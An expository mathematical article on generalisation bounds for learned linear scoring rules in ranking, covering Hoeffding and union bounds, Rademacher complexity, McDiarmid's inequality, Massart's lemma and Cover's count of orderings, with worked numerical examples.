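# Generalisation bounds for learned scoring rules: Rademacher complexity and the number of induced orderings

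## What is a learned scoring rule, and what does a generalisation guarantee promise about it?

A learned scoring rule is a function, fitted to data, that gives each candidate a number so that a program can rank the candidates or pick the one with the highest score. Search engines are the standard example. When a user types a query, the engine collects documents that might answer it, scores each one with the rule, and shows them in decreasing order of score. The engine's builders chose the rule because it ranked well on past queries. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse the rule can do on new queries than it did on the past ones. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies what one may conclude from performance on a finite sample.

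The same arrangement is also used outside search. A natural-language parser scores the possible grammatical analyses of a sentence (parse trees) and returns the best one. A greedy algorithm, which builds a solution one item at a time without going back, needs an order in which to consider the items. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) gives the example of packing a knapsack in decreasing order of value, or of value divided by size. Solvers for integer programs (optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers) split a problem into branches and can use scores to decide which branch to take. A reward model, trained on human judgements of a chatbot's answers, ranks several answers to one prompt. "Proper scoring rules", the formulas that grade probability forecasts, are a different subject.

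### Lists, candidates and losses

One training example is a list, meaning an input together with its set of candidates. In search the input is the query and the candidates are the documents. The training set has n lists with at most r candidates each; in the benchmark datasets that Tewari and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Generalization error bounds for learning to rank*, had in view, r could easily lie between 100 and 1,000. Each candidate comes with d features, numbers that describe it in relation to the input, such as the share of the query's words that appear in the document. A scoring rule is linear when the score of a candidate with features x is the inner product

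$$\langle w, x\rangle = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d ,$$

where w is the weight vector. Learning a linear rule means choosing w.

Here is one query with three documents and two features, scored with two different weight vectors.

| Document | Word match | Links to the page | Score with w = (2, 1) | Score with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
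| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With w = (2, 1) the order is A, B, C. With w = (1, 1) it is B, A, C. A scores higher than B exactly when w₁ is more than 1.5 times w₂. The vectors (4, 2) and (2.1, 1) also meet this condition, and they produce the same order as (2, 1) although every score is different.

A single weight vector w is used to score every document, however long the list. A more general linear rule could let each document's score depend on the features of every document in the list and on the order in which they arrive. For r documents with d features each, it would have r²d weights. Tewari and Chaudhuri prove that this generality doesn't help with ranking if shuffling the documents must shuffle their scores in the same way. Under that requirement, the general rule can only score each document with the same w and add a constant to every score in the list, which doesn't change the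 order.

An order-based loss measures how bad an order is, as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the scores only through the order in which they put the candidates (with some fixed convention for ties). The simplest is 0 if the top document is relevant and 1 if it is not. A finer one is 1 minus the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of search quality. Suppose a human judge grades documents A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0. A grade y gives a gain of 2^y − 1, so the gains are 3, 1 and 0. A document in position i contributes its gain divided by log₂(1 + i), and NDCG is the total divided by the largest possible total. The order A, B, C has the largest possible total, 3 + 0.63 = 3.63. The order B, A, C has a total of 1 + 1.89 = 2.89, so its NDCG is about 0.80 and its loss is about 0.20.

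Order-based losses are hard to minimise directly. A small change in w usually leaves the order and the loss unchanged, but the loss may jump when two documents swap places. As Tewari and Chaudhuri describe, researchers instead minimise a smoother surrogate loss and hope that the order-based loss falls too. A guarantee for the order-based loss should therefore hold however the weights were chosen.

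### Risk on the training lists and on new ones

Write ℓ(w, z) for the loss of weight vector w on a list z, where z includes the judge's grades. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training lists z₁, …, zₙ, and the population risk is the expected loss on a new list:

$$\hat R(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w, z_i), \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\ell(w,z)] .$$

The generalisation gap is R(w) − R̂(w), the population risk minus the empirical risk. Anyone with the training set can compute the empirical risk. The population risk is what matters to future users, but computing it would require the whole distribution of queries, which nobody has.

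Two assumptions connect the two quantities. The training lists must be independent draws from one distribution, and new lists must come from that same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the results are not valid without them, and gives the example of a language model that learns from the Wall Street Journal and is then applied to Twitter. Independence would fail if, for example, the training set consisted of 1,000 copies of one randomly chosen query. A rule that succeeds on half of all queries would then have an empirical risk of either 0 or 1, which is always off by a half. Only the lists must be independent of each other. Documents within a list may depend on each other in any way, so 1,000 queries with 100 documents each count as a sample of 1,000, not 100,000.

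Even under these assumptions, a training set can be unlucky. For example, all 1,000 queries might happen to be easy. So the most one can hope to prove has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the gap is at most ε". The probability comes from the random draw of lists for the training set. Once the lists are drawn, the gap for a given rule is a fixed number, and δ limits the chance of a draw for which that gap exceeds ε. Learning theorists call such statements "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

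### One rule, fixed in advance

Take a single weight vector and fix it before looking at any data. Its losses on the training lists are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation R(w), and the empirical risk is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray:

$$P\big(|\hat R(w) - R(w)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

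Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat R(w) - R(w)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the error is about 0.043. If the rule's average loss on the training lists is 0.20, the interval for its population risk is 0.157 to 0.243. An interval computed this way misses the population risk for at most one training set in twenty. If we need only an upper bound on the population risk, we can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the error to 0.039.

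Under this formula, halving the error takes four times as many lists, whereas increasing the confidence by cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the error only from 0.043 to 0.064. Neither the number of features nor the length of the lists appears in the formula.

### Why the same calculation fails for a rule chosen on the data

The argument applies only to a scoring rule fixed in advance, so it fails for a rule that training picks because it does well on the training lists.

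Hoeffding's formula can fail badly for a rule chosen on the same queries used to test it. Suppose each query has two documents, one of them relevant, and each document has 1,000 features that are independent random numbers. Rule 1 ranks by the first feature alone, rule 2 by the second, and so on, so every rule has a population risk of 1/2. If we test all 1,000 rules on 10 queries and keep the best, any particular rule gets all 10 right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. In that case the winner has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 1/2, a gap of 0.5. For a rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's formula with n = 10 says the gap exceeds 0.43 at most 5% of the time. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, when there are enough poor archers that one of them will probably hit the bull's eye.

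The argument fails because it assumes that the losses are independent with expectation R(w). When w depends on the training set, each loss depends on all the lists through the choice of w. In the picture given by *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), every rule has its own collection of bad training sets, on which the rule's empirical risk is far from its population risk. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that each collection is improbable, but does not identify the training sets in it. Training picks the rule after the training set is drawn, so it may well pick one for which that set is bad.

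*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a worst-case example in which a classifier has to tell numbers below 0.5 from numbers above it. The classifier stores the labels of its training points and answers "above" for everything else. Its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is 1/2 for every training sample, however large.

One solution is to hold back some lists, train on the others, and measure the finished rule on the held-out lists. The rule is fixed in advance of those lists, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. This is usually the best way to get a numerical bound, but it requires graded lists that could have been used to improve the rule. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* also objects that this approach explains the rule's success on unseen data only by its success on unseen data. Applying the fixed-rule formula to the training lists themselves is risky. *When Is Accuracy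 Evidence?* (2026) does so in its simulations, but only as a diagnostic for comparison, and checks empirically how often the formula holds.

### Paying for the choice

A guarantee that uses the training lists alone has to cover every rule that training might have picked. Uniform convergence is the statement that the gap is small for all of them at once. For rules taken one at a time, the Hoeffding guarantee reads

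$$\text{for every } w:\quad P\big(|\hat R(w)-R(w)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

while uniform convergence reads

$$P\big(\text{for every } w:\ |\hat R(w)-R(w)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The words "for every w" are now inside the probability, so all the rules share one collection of bad training sets, which has probability at most δ. For any training set outside this collection, the empirical risk of every rule is within ε of its true risk. This includes the selected rule, whatever surrogate loss or search procedure was used to select it.

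For a finite class of rules the proof takes two lines. The union bound is the fact that the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let there be M rules, fixed before the data arrive. For each one, the event that its empirical risk is off by ε or more has probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), so the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M rules together,

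$$|\hat R(w) - R(w)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The only change from the formula for one rule is the M inside the logarithm. With δ = 0.05 the errors are as follows.

| Number of rules M | Error, n = 1,000 | Error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.110 | 0.035 |

A thousand rules raise the error from 0.043 to 0.073, and fewer than three times as many lists would bring it back to 0.043. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the log M term to having to learn which of M predictors is best. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets it as a description length, because naming one member of a class of M takes about log M symbols. A rule with a short description can store little of the chance patterns in a training set.

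The bound also covers the random features above. With 10 queries and 1,000 rules, it limits the gap to 0.73, which is larger than the gap of 0.5 for the rule that won by luck. The bound holds but is nearly useless here, as expected with only 10 queries.

Uniform convergence also bounds how much worse the selected rule can be than the best one in the class. Let ŵ be the rule with the lowest empirical risk and w* the rule in the class with the lowest population risk. Then R(ŵ) ≤ R̂(ŵ) + ε ≤ R̂(w*) + ε ≤ R(w*) + 2ε, where the middle step holds because ŵ has the lowest empirical risk. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 lists, the population risk of ŵ is at most 0.146 above that of w*. That risk may still be high, because the best rule in the class may be poor.

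Zhao derives a better rate for the case where the loss takes only the values 0 and 1 and training finds a rule with no errors. A rule whose population risk exceeds ε makes no errors on n independent lists with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the M rules has a risk above ε and still makes no errors is at most Me^(−εn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with zero empirical risk has a population risk of at most ln(M/δ)/n. For 1,000 rules and 1,000 lists, that is about 0.010 instead of 0.073. But learned rules seldom rank the training set perfectly, and it is the square-root form that extends to the general case.

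M can be large because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm, but the guarantee is useful only if ln M is small compared with n. Seldin gives an example in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday is on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the training set is a sample of n, and the class contains all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" and "odd" to the IDs. Some rule always fits the sample perfectly, but its expected risk is at least 1/4, because at least half of the students are not in the sample and its predictions for them are no better than guesses. Here ln M is 2n ln 2, which grows in proportion to n, so the bound stays above 0.83 however many students there are.

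### Infinitely many weight vectors

A linear scoring rule has real-valued weights, so the number of possible rules, M, is infinite rather than 1,000. The sum in the union bound is then also infinite, and the formula gives no guarantee. Zhao writes that the finite-class theorem "fails literally" in this case.

If a computer stores each of the d weights in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32d) weight vectors, so the formula gives a finite bound. With 1,000 lists, the bound on the error is 0.34 for 10 features and 1.05 for 100. The second figure is vacuous, since a loss between 0 and 1 can never be off by more than 1. It is also odd for a guarantee to depend on how the weights are stored, since storing the same weights in 64 bits would make the bound worse without changing any ranking.

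The union bound is loose here because it treats every weight vector as if it had a separate chance of being lucky. Seldin notes that similar rules tend to be lucky on the same data, so the richness of a class matters more than the number of rules in it. The vectors (2, 1), (4, 2) and (2.1, 1) put documents A, B and C in the same order and have the same loss on that list. On any given training set, the infinitely many weight vectors together produce only finitely many different orders. The union bound cannot use this number directly as M, because it needs a finite class fixed beforehand, and which vectors agree depends on the training lists. Vectors that agree on every training list can also rank a new list differently and have different population risks. The usual solution is Rademacher complexity, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, count among the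 central tools of classical learning theory. It can measure an infinite class by its behaviour on the training lists alone.

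## How does Rademacher complexity turn a training average into a guarantee?

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of scoring rules measures how well the rules' losses on the training lists can match a sequence of coin flips. If almost every sequence has some rule in the class that matches it, a low empirical risk is weak evidence, because some rule would probably have reached it by luck. The main theorem bounds the population risk of every rule in the class at once, even if the class is infinite. The bound is the rule's empirical risk plus twice this complexity, plus a term for the chance of an unlucky training set.

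### Matching random signs

Fix the training lists z₁, …, zₙ and flip a fair coin for each. Let σᵢ be +1 if the coin for list i shows heads and −1 if it shows tails. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_w \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\right],$$

where S stands for the training set and "sup", the supremum, is the largest value over all weight vectors w (or the smallest upper limit, if there is no largest value). The expectation is over the coin flips only. For one set of flips, the sum is the total loss on the heads lists minus the total loss on the tails lists, and the supremum picks the rule for which this difference is largest. A high complexity therefore means that, for a typical random split of the lists, some rule does badly on one part and well on the other.

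A class with a single rule has complexity 0. Its losses are fixed and each sign σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the signed sum of the losses has expectation 0. With two rules, we can choose the one with the larger sum after the signs are drawn. Suppose rule A has losses 0 and 1 on two lists, and rule B has losses 1 and 0.

| Signs | Value for rule A | Value for rule B | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
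| +, + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, − | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, + | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, − | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The four numbers in the last column average to 1/4, which is the complexity of this class.

The complexity of two rules can also be calculated from the fact that the larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. If a and b are the two rules' signed sums of losses, the first part has expectation 0, so the complexity is the expected value of |a − b|, divided by 2n. Lists on which the rules have equal losses contribute nothing to a − b. With three lists and losses of 0 or 1, two rules that differ on one list have complexity 1/6. If they differ on all three, |a − b| is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, so its average is 1.5 and the complexity is 1.5/6 = 1/4. Two rules that differ on all of 1,000 lists have a complexity of only about 0.013, because the average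 size of a sum of n random signs grows like √n and we divide it by 2n.

At the other extreme, a class can produce every pattern of 0/1 losses on the training lists. Whatever the flips, some rule in the class has loss 1 on all the heads lists and loss 0 on all the tails lists. That rule's value is the share of heads, which averages 1/2, so the complexity is 1/2. Adding more lists doesn't lower it as long as the class can still produce every pattern.

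For yes-or-no classification, Koltchinskii (2001) observes in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* that finding the supremum for one set of signs amounts to training a classifier on the same inputs with randomly assigned labels. A reasonable class should separate positive from negative examples when the labels are right and fail when they are random.

Published bounds have different constants because they define Rademacher complexity differently. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use 2/n where the formula above has 1/n, and take the absolute value of the sum before the supremum. With the absolute value, a single rule no longer has complexity 0. For example, a rule with loss 1 on both of two lists has complexity 1/2 with the 1/n factor and 1 with theirs. The version without absolute values, used from here on, is enough for the one-sided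 guarantee that users of a scoring rule usually want.

### The theorem

Let the losses lie between 0 and 1, let the n training lists be independent draws from one distribution, and fix the class of rules before drawing them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every weight vector w in the class satisfies

$$R(w)\;\le\;\hat R(w)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

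Everything on the right is a function of the training set and δ. The proof concerns a single random quantity, the largest gap in the class,

$$G(S)=\sup_w\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big).$$

If G(S) is small, the gap of the rule that training selects is also small, however training selects it. The proof first shows that G(S) is probably close to its expectation. It then bounds that expectation by twice the expected complexity, and replaces the expected complexity with the complexity measured on the data.

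### The largest gap stays near its expectation

Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent numbers, and G(S) is not an average. McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, extends the result to any function of independent inputs that no single input can change by much. If replacing the i-th input changes f by at most cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are, then for every t > 0

$$P\big(f-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\big)\le \exp\left(\frac{-2t^2}{c_1^2+\dots+c_n^2}\right),$$

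and the same bound holds for the probability that f falls t or more below its expectation.

Yufei Zhao, in *Concentration of measure*, a chapter of lecture notes on probabilistic combinatorics, proves the inequality by revealing the inputs one at a time. Let Yᵢ be the expected value of f once the first i inputs are known. Then Y₀ is the expectation of f, Yₙ is f itself, and each step Yᵢ − Yᵢ₋₁ has mean zero given what came before (probabilists call such a sequence a martingale). Because the inputs are independent, each step also lies in an interval of length cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma says that a mean-zero variable X in an interval of length c satisfies E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8) for every λ. We apply the lemma to the steps one after another, starting from the last, and get

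$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}f)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2(c_1^2+\dots+c_n^2)/8}.$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that f exceeds its expectation by t or more is at most the right-hand side times exp(−λt). Setting λ = 4t/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) minimises this product and gives McDiarmid's bound.

For the largest gap, replace one training list with another. Each rule's empirical risk is an average of n losses between 0 and 1, so it moves by at most 1/n. If every rule's gap moves by at most 1/n, then the largest gap does too. Every cᵢ is therefore 1/n, their squares add up to 1/n, and the bound becomes exp(−2nt²), exactly as for a single average. Setting this equal to δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

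$$G(S)\le \mathbb{E}\,G(S)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

This step doesn't depend on the size of the class, which affects only the expectation, and McDiarmid's inequality doesn't bound the expectation. Zhao's notes give an example from graph theory, in which Shamir and Spencer showed in 1987 that the number of colours needed for a random graph stays close to its mean, without knowing the mean. For a scoring rule, we also need to bound the expected largest gap, which is 0.46 in the earlier example of 1,000 rules that each rank by one random feature, tested on 10 queries.

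### A second sample and random swaps

To bound the expected gap, imagine a second training set z′₁, …, z′ₙ, drawn independently from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it. Learning theorists call it a ghost sample, and its only purpose is to replace the unknown population risk with something that looks like an empirical risk. Write R̂′(w) for the average loss on the ghost sample. Its expectation is R(w), so

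$$\mathbb{E}_S\sup_w\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)=\mathbb{E}_S\sup_w\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\hat R'(w)-\hat R(w)\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\sup_w\big(\hat R'(w)-\hat R(w)\big).$$

The inequality holds because we can choose a different rule for each ghost sample on the right, but must use the same rule for all of them on the left.

The right-hand side is now the expected supremum of an average of terms ℓ(w, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ). The lists zᵢ and z′ᵢ come from the same distribution and are independent, so exchanging them changes no probabilities. But the exchange flips the sign of the i-th term. We may therefore decide by coin flip, separately for each i, whether to exchange the pair, and the expectation stays the same:

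$$\mathbb{E}\sup_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(w,z'_i)-\ell(w,z_i)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sup_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell(w,z'_i)-\ell(w,z_i)\big).$$

Finally, split the sum into a part for the ghost sample and a part for the training set, and let each part have its own supremum. This can only increase the total. A random sign has the same distribution as its negative, so each part is equal to the expected Rademacher complexity, the average of Rad_S over training sets. Hence

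$$\mathbb{E}\,G(S)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_S .$$

The theorem has a factor of 2 because this split involves two samples, each of which contributes one complexity. The resulting bound can be loose. For the 1,000 random features and 10 queries, the expected complexity and the expected largest gap are both 0.46, so the bound of 0.92 is twice the true value. But no smaller factor works in general, as a class of memorising rules shows. For every finite collection of lists, this class contains a rule with loss 0 on that collection and loss 1 on all other lists. If the distribution never produces the same list twice, the rule that has memorised the whole training set has a gap of 1, the largest possible. The class produces every pattern of 0/1 losses on the training lists, so its complexity is 1/2, and twice that is exactly 1.

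Koltchinskii also gives a lower bound: when both quantities are defined with absolute values, the expected largest deviation is at least half the expected complexity minus 1/(2√n). If the complexity is still 0.5 at 1,000 lists, the expected largest deviation is at least 0.23, and no proof of uniform convergence can bound it below that. But the largest deviation is that of the worst rule in the class, which may not be the rule that training selects.

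The use of a second sample predates the random signs. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when the observed frequencies of a whole class of events approach their probabilities together. They had drafted the result by July 1966 and announced it in 1968, according to a later reprint of the paper. Suppose that some event's frequency in a sample of size n differs from its probability by more than ε. If n is at least 2/ε², the event's frequency in a second sample of the same size is within ε/2 of its probability at least half the time. When it is, the two frequencies differ by at least ε/2. The probability that some event has an error above ε is therefore at most twice the probability that the two samples differ by at least ε/2 on some event. This second comparison uses only observed frequencies, not the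 unknown probabilities.

Where the modern proof swaps pairs, Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all (2n)! orders of the combined sample. For fixed points, only finitely many subsets of the sample can be picked out by events in the class, and for each subset at most a share 2exp(−ε²n/8) of the orders produces a large disagreement. If m(2n) is the largest possible number of such subsets of 2n points, the probability that any event is off by more than ε is at most

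$$4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

For the events "x is at most a" on a line, m(2n) is 2n + 1, so with 1,000 points and δ = 0.05 the formula bounds the error by 0.31.

Koltchinskii traces the use of random signs in this field to his own work in 1981, Pollard's in 1982 and especially Giné and Zinn's in 1984, and writes that it substantially simplified the original proofs. For a long time, random signs were used only in proofs. His 2001 paper proposed computing the signed supremum on real data and using it as a penalty for large classes, because the standard penalties based on worst-case counts are conservative upper bounds on it.

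### From the expected complexity to the measured one

The expected complexity is an average over training sets that nobody has drawn. Fortunately Rad_S is also a function of n independent lists, and replacing one list changes each signed average by at most 1/n, so it changes Rad_S by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies again, this time to the chance that Rad_S falls below its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ/2,

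$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_S\le \mathrm{Rad}_S+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The largest gap exceeds its expectation by at most one square-root term. That expectation is at most twice the expected complexity. Replacing the expected complexity with the measured one adds another square-root term, which the factor of 2 doubles, so the theorem has three such terms in total. Each of the two uses of McDiarmid's inequality fails with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

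With δ = 0.05, the last term of the theorem is 0.129 for 1,000 lists and 0.041 for 10,000. A class with one rule has complexity 0, so for 1,000 lists the theorem bounds its gap by 0.129, while Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.039. Applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, to G(S) − 2Rad_S, reduces 0.129 to 0.116 by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). This works because G(S) − 2Rad_S changes by at most 3/n when one list changes and has an expectation of at most 0. Koltchinskii combines the two steps this way and credits the improvement to Don Hush and Clint Scovel. If a bound on the complexity holds for every possible training set, it also holds for the expected complexity, so the measured complexity is unnecessary and the factor of 3 in the last term becomes 1.

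Bartlett and Mendelson proved a risk bound of this kind for general losses in 2002, using the ghost sample and sign swaps described above. They also showed that the complexity measured on one training set, even with a single draw of the signs, is close to its expectation. Their main theorem has a larger last term, √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), partly because they first subtract a reference loss from every loss, which lets each term range over an interval of length 2. They credit Koltchinskii and Panchenko with an earlier bound of the same type for classifiers judged by their margins, meaning how far a score lies on the right side of zero. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2004) stress in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* that such bounds are attractive because they require no prior knowledge of the distribution.

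These bounds require the class to be fixed before the data arrive. The proof can swap zᵢ and z′ᵢ only if the supremum runs over the same rules before and after. If the class depends on the training lists, a swap may change it, and Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) note in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* that the classical arguments cannot be applied. Without this condition, one could declare the selected rule to be the whole class after training, obtain a complexity of 0, and "prove" that a rule which memorised its training set will do well on new lists.

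The argument also needs the supremum over rules to be a random variable, since otherwise its expectation is undefined, and this can fail when there are uncountably many rules. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had to settle this in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, where they wrote out the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their version covers the sign swaps, McDiarmid's inequality, the resulting bound with the expected complexity, and Massart's lemma. They prove the bound for countable classes, then extend it to uncountable classes that meet certain conditions, including that the loss varies continuously with the rule's parameters. Order-based losses jump as the parameters change, so the extension doesn't cover them. But a computer can store only countably many weight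 vectors, and the bound for countable classes is enough for those.

### Massart's lemma

The theorem is useful only if we can compute Rad_S or bound it from above. Computing it directly means finding the best-matching rule for one set of signs after another, and Bartlett and Mendelson remark that this optimisation is hard for interesting classes. Massart's lemma avoids this search and bounds Rad_S by counting. The statistician Pascal Massart published it in 2000 with the following short proof.

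Let A be a finite set of N vectors in n dimensions, each of Euclidean length at most B. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\max_{a\in A}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i a_i\le B\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

Call the left-hand side μ and take any λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality exp(λμ) is at most the expectation of exp(λ max Σσᵢaᵢ). The exponential of a maximum is the largest of N positive numbers, and it is at most their sum. Therefore

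$$e^{\lambda\mu}\le\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}_\sigma\, e^{\lambda\sum_i\sigma_ia_i}=\sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{\lambda a_i}+e^{-\lambda a_i}}2 .$$

The product appears because the signs are independent. Each factor is at most exp(λ²aᵢ²/2), as one sees by comparing the power series of the two sides term by term. So the product for one vector is at most exp(λ²B²/2), and the whole sum is at most N exp(λ²B²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

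$$\mu\le\frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda B^2}2 .$$

For N > 1, the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/B, where it equals B√(2 ln N). For N = 1, we let λ shrink towards 0. The maximum of N signed sums grows this slowly with N because any one sum is very unlikely to be very large.

To apply the lemma, let A be the set of loss vectors (ℓ(w, z₁), …, ℓ(w, zₙ)) that the class produces on the training lists. A vector with n entries between 0 and 1 has length at most √n. Dividing by n gives the plain form,

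$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} .$$

A small change halves this. Subtract the same fixed vector c from every loss vector. Each signed sum then changes by Σσᵢcᵢ, which is the same for all rules and has expectation 0, so the expected maximum doesn't change. The lengths do. If every entry of c is 1/2, the new entries lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the vectors have length at most √n/2. Massart's lemma now gives the centred form,

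$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}} .$$

The table below compares the two forms with exact complexities. In the random-features row, the exact value is an average over training sets, and N is at most 1,000 because two rules may have the same losses.

| Class | Exact complexity | Centred form | Plain form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules, opposite 0/1 losses on 2 lists | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
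| Two rules, opposite 0/1 losses on 1,000 lists | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 random features, 10 lists | 0.46 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Every 0/1 pattern on n lists, N = 2ⁿ | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

When the losses lie between 0 and 1, the complexity can't exceed 1, so the last two entries in the plain column are useless. In those rows, the centred form is within a third of the exact value.

Centring helps more when all the rules have the same loss on some lists, because c can cancel that loss. This happens, for example, when a list has only one candidate. If three quarters of the lists are like this, the centred vectors have length at most √n/4 instead of √n/2, which halves the centred bound above. Queries that every rule gets wrong raise the empirical risk without adding to the complexity.

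Putting the centred form into the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the class,

$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For a finite class, this bound is worse than the union bound. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 lists and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 0.25, whereas the one-sided union bound gives 0.07. Its advantage is that N counts loss vectors on the training lists, so N may be finite even when the class is infinite. N may also depend on the lists, since Rad_S averages over signs with the lists held fixed.

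For example, there are infinitely many events of the form "x is at most a", but on 1,000 points they produce at most 1,001 different vectors. Applying the theorem in both directions, with δ/2 for each, limits the error to 0.26, compared with 0.31 from the 1971 formula. The count of 1,001 holds for every sample of 1,000 points, so the measured complexity isn't needed, and the limit falls to 0.16. For a scoring rule with an order-based loss, two weight vectors that order the candidates in every training list the same way have the same loss vector, so N is at most the number of ordering patterns.

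## How many different orderings can a linear scoring rule produce?

A linear scoring rule with d features can put m candidates in roughly m^(2(d−1)) different orders, up to a constant factor that depends on d. For ten candidates with three features each, it can produce at most 1,742 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. This limit comes from the geometry of ties, which also limits the number of ordering patterns on n training lists (the pattern count, N_S) and therefore the N in Massart's lemma.

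### Cells in weight space

Two candidates with features x and y have equal scores when ⟨w, x − y⟩ = 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. x scores higher on one side of the hyperplane, and y scores higher on the other. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide weight space into cells. Weight vectors in the same cell lie on the same side of every hyperplane, so they produce the same order. If two vectors are in different cells, at least one hyperplane separates them, and they order that pair differently. The number of orders without ties is therefore the number of cells.

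In the earlier search example with three documents and two features, A and B tie on the line w₁ = 1.5w₂, A and C on w₂ = −6w₁, and B and C on w₁ = −3.5w₂. These three lines through the origin cut the plane into six cells, so each of the 3! = 6 orders occurs for some w. Document C has the lowest value of both features, so it always comes last when both weights are positive, and only the orders A, B, C and B, A, C are possible. The other four orders need a negative weight.

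### Cover's theorem

The general count is due to the information theorist Thomas Cover. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, describes an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes, and asks how many rankings the judge can reach by changing the weights. For m candidates in general position (roughly, without special coincidences among their features), the number Q(m, d) satisfies

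$$Q(m+1,d)=Q(m,d)+m\,Q(m,d-1).$$

The starting values are Q(m, 1) = 2 for m ≥ 2 and Q(2, d) = 2. The first holds because a single weight can only sort the candidates in ascending or descending order, and the second because two candidates have only two orders.

The proof of the recurrence adds one new candidate to m old ones. This adds m hyperplanes, one for the new candidate's tie with each old candidate. Let H be one of them. H splits each old cell it passes through in two, so it adds one cell for each piece into which the old hyperplanes cut H. For weight vectors within H, a candidate's score depends only on the projection of its features onto H, which has d − 1 dimensions. The pieces of H therefore correspond to the orders of m points in d − 1 dimensions, and there are Q(m, d − 1) of them.

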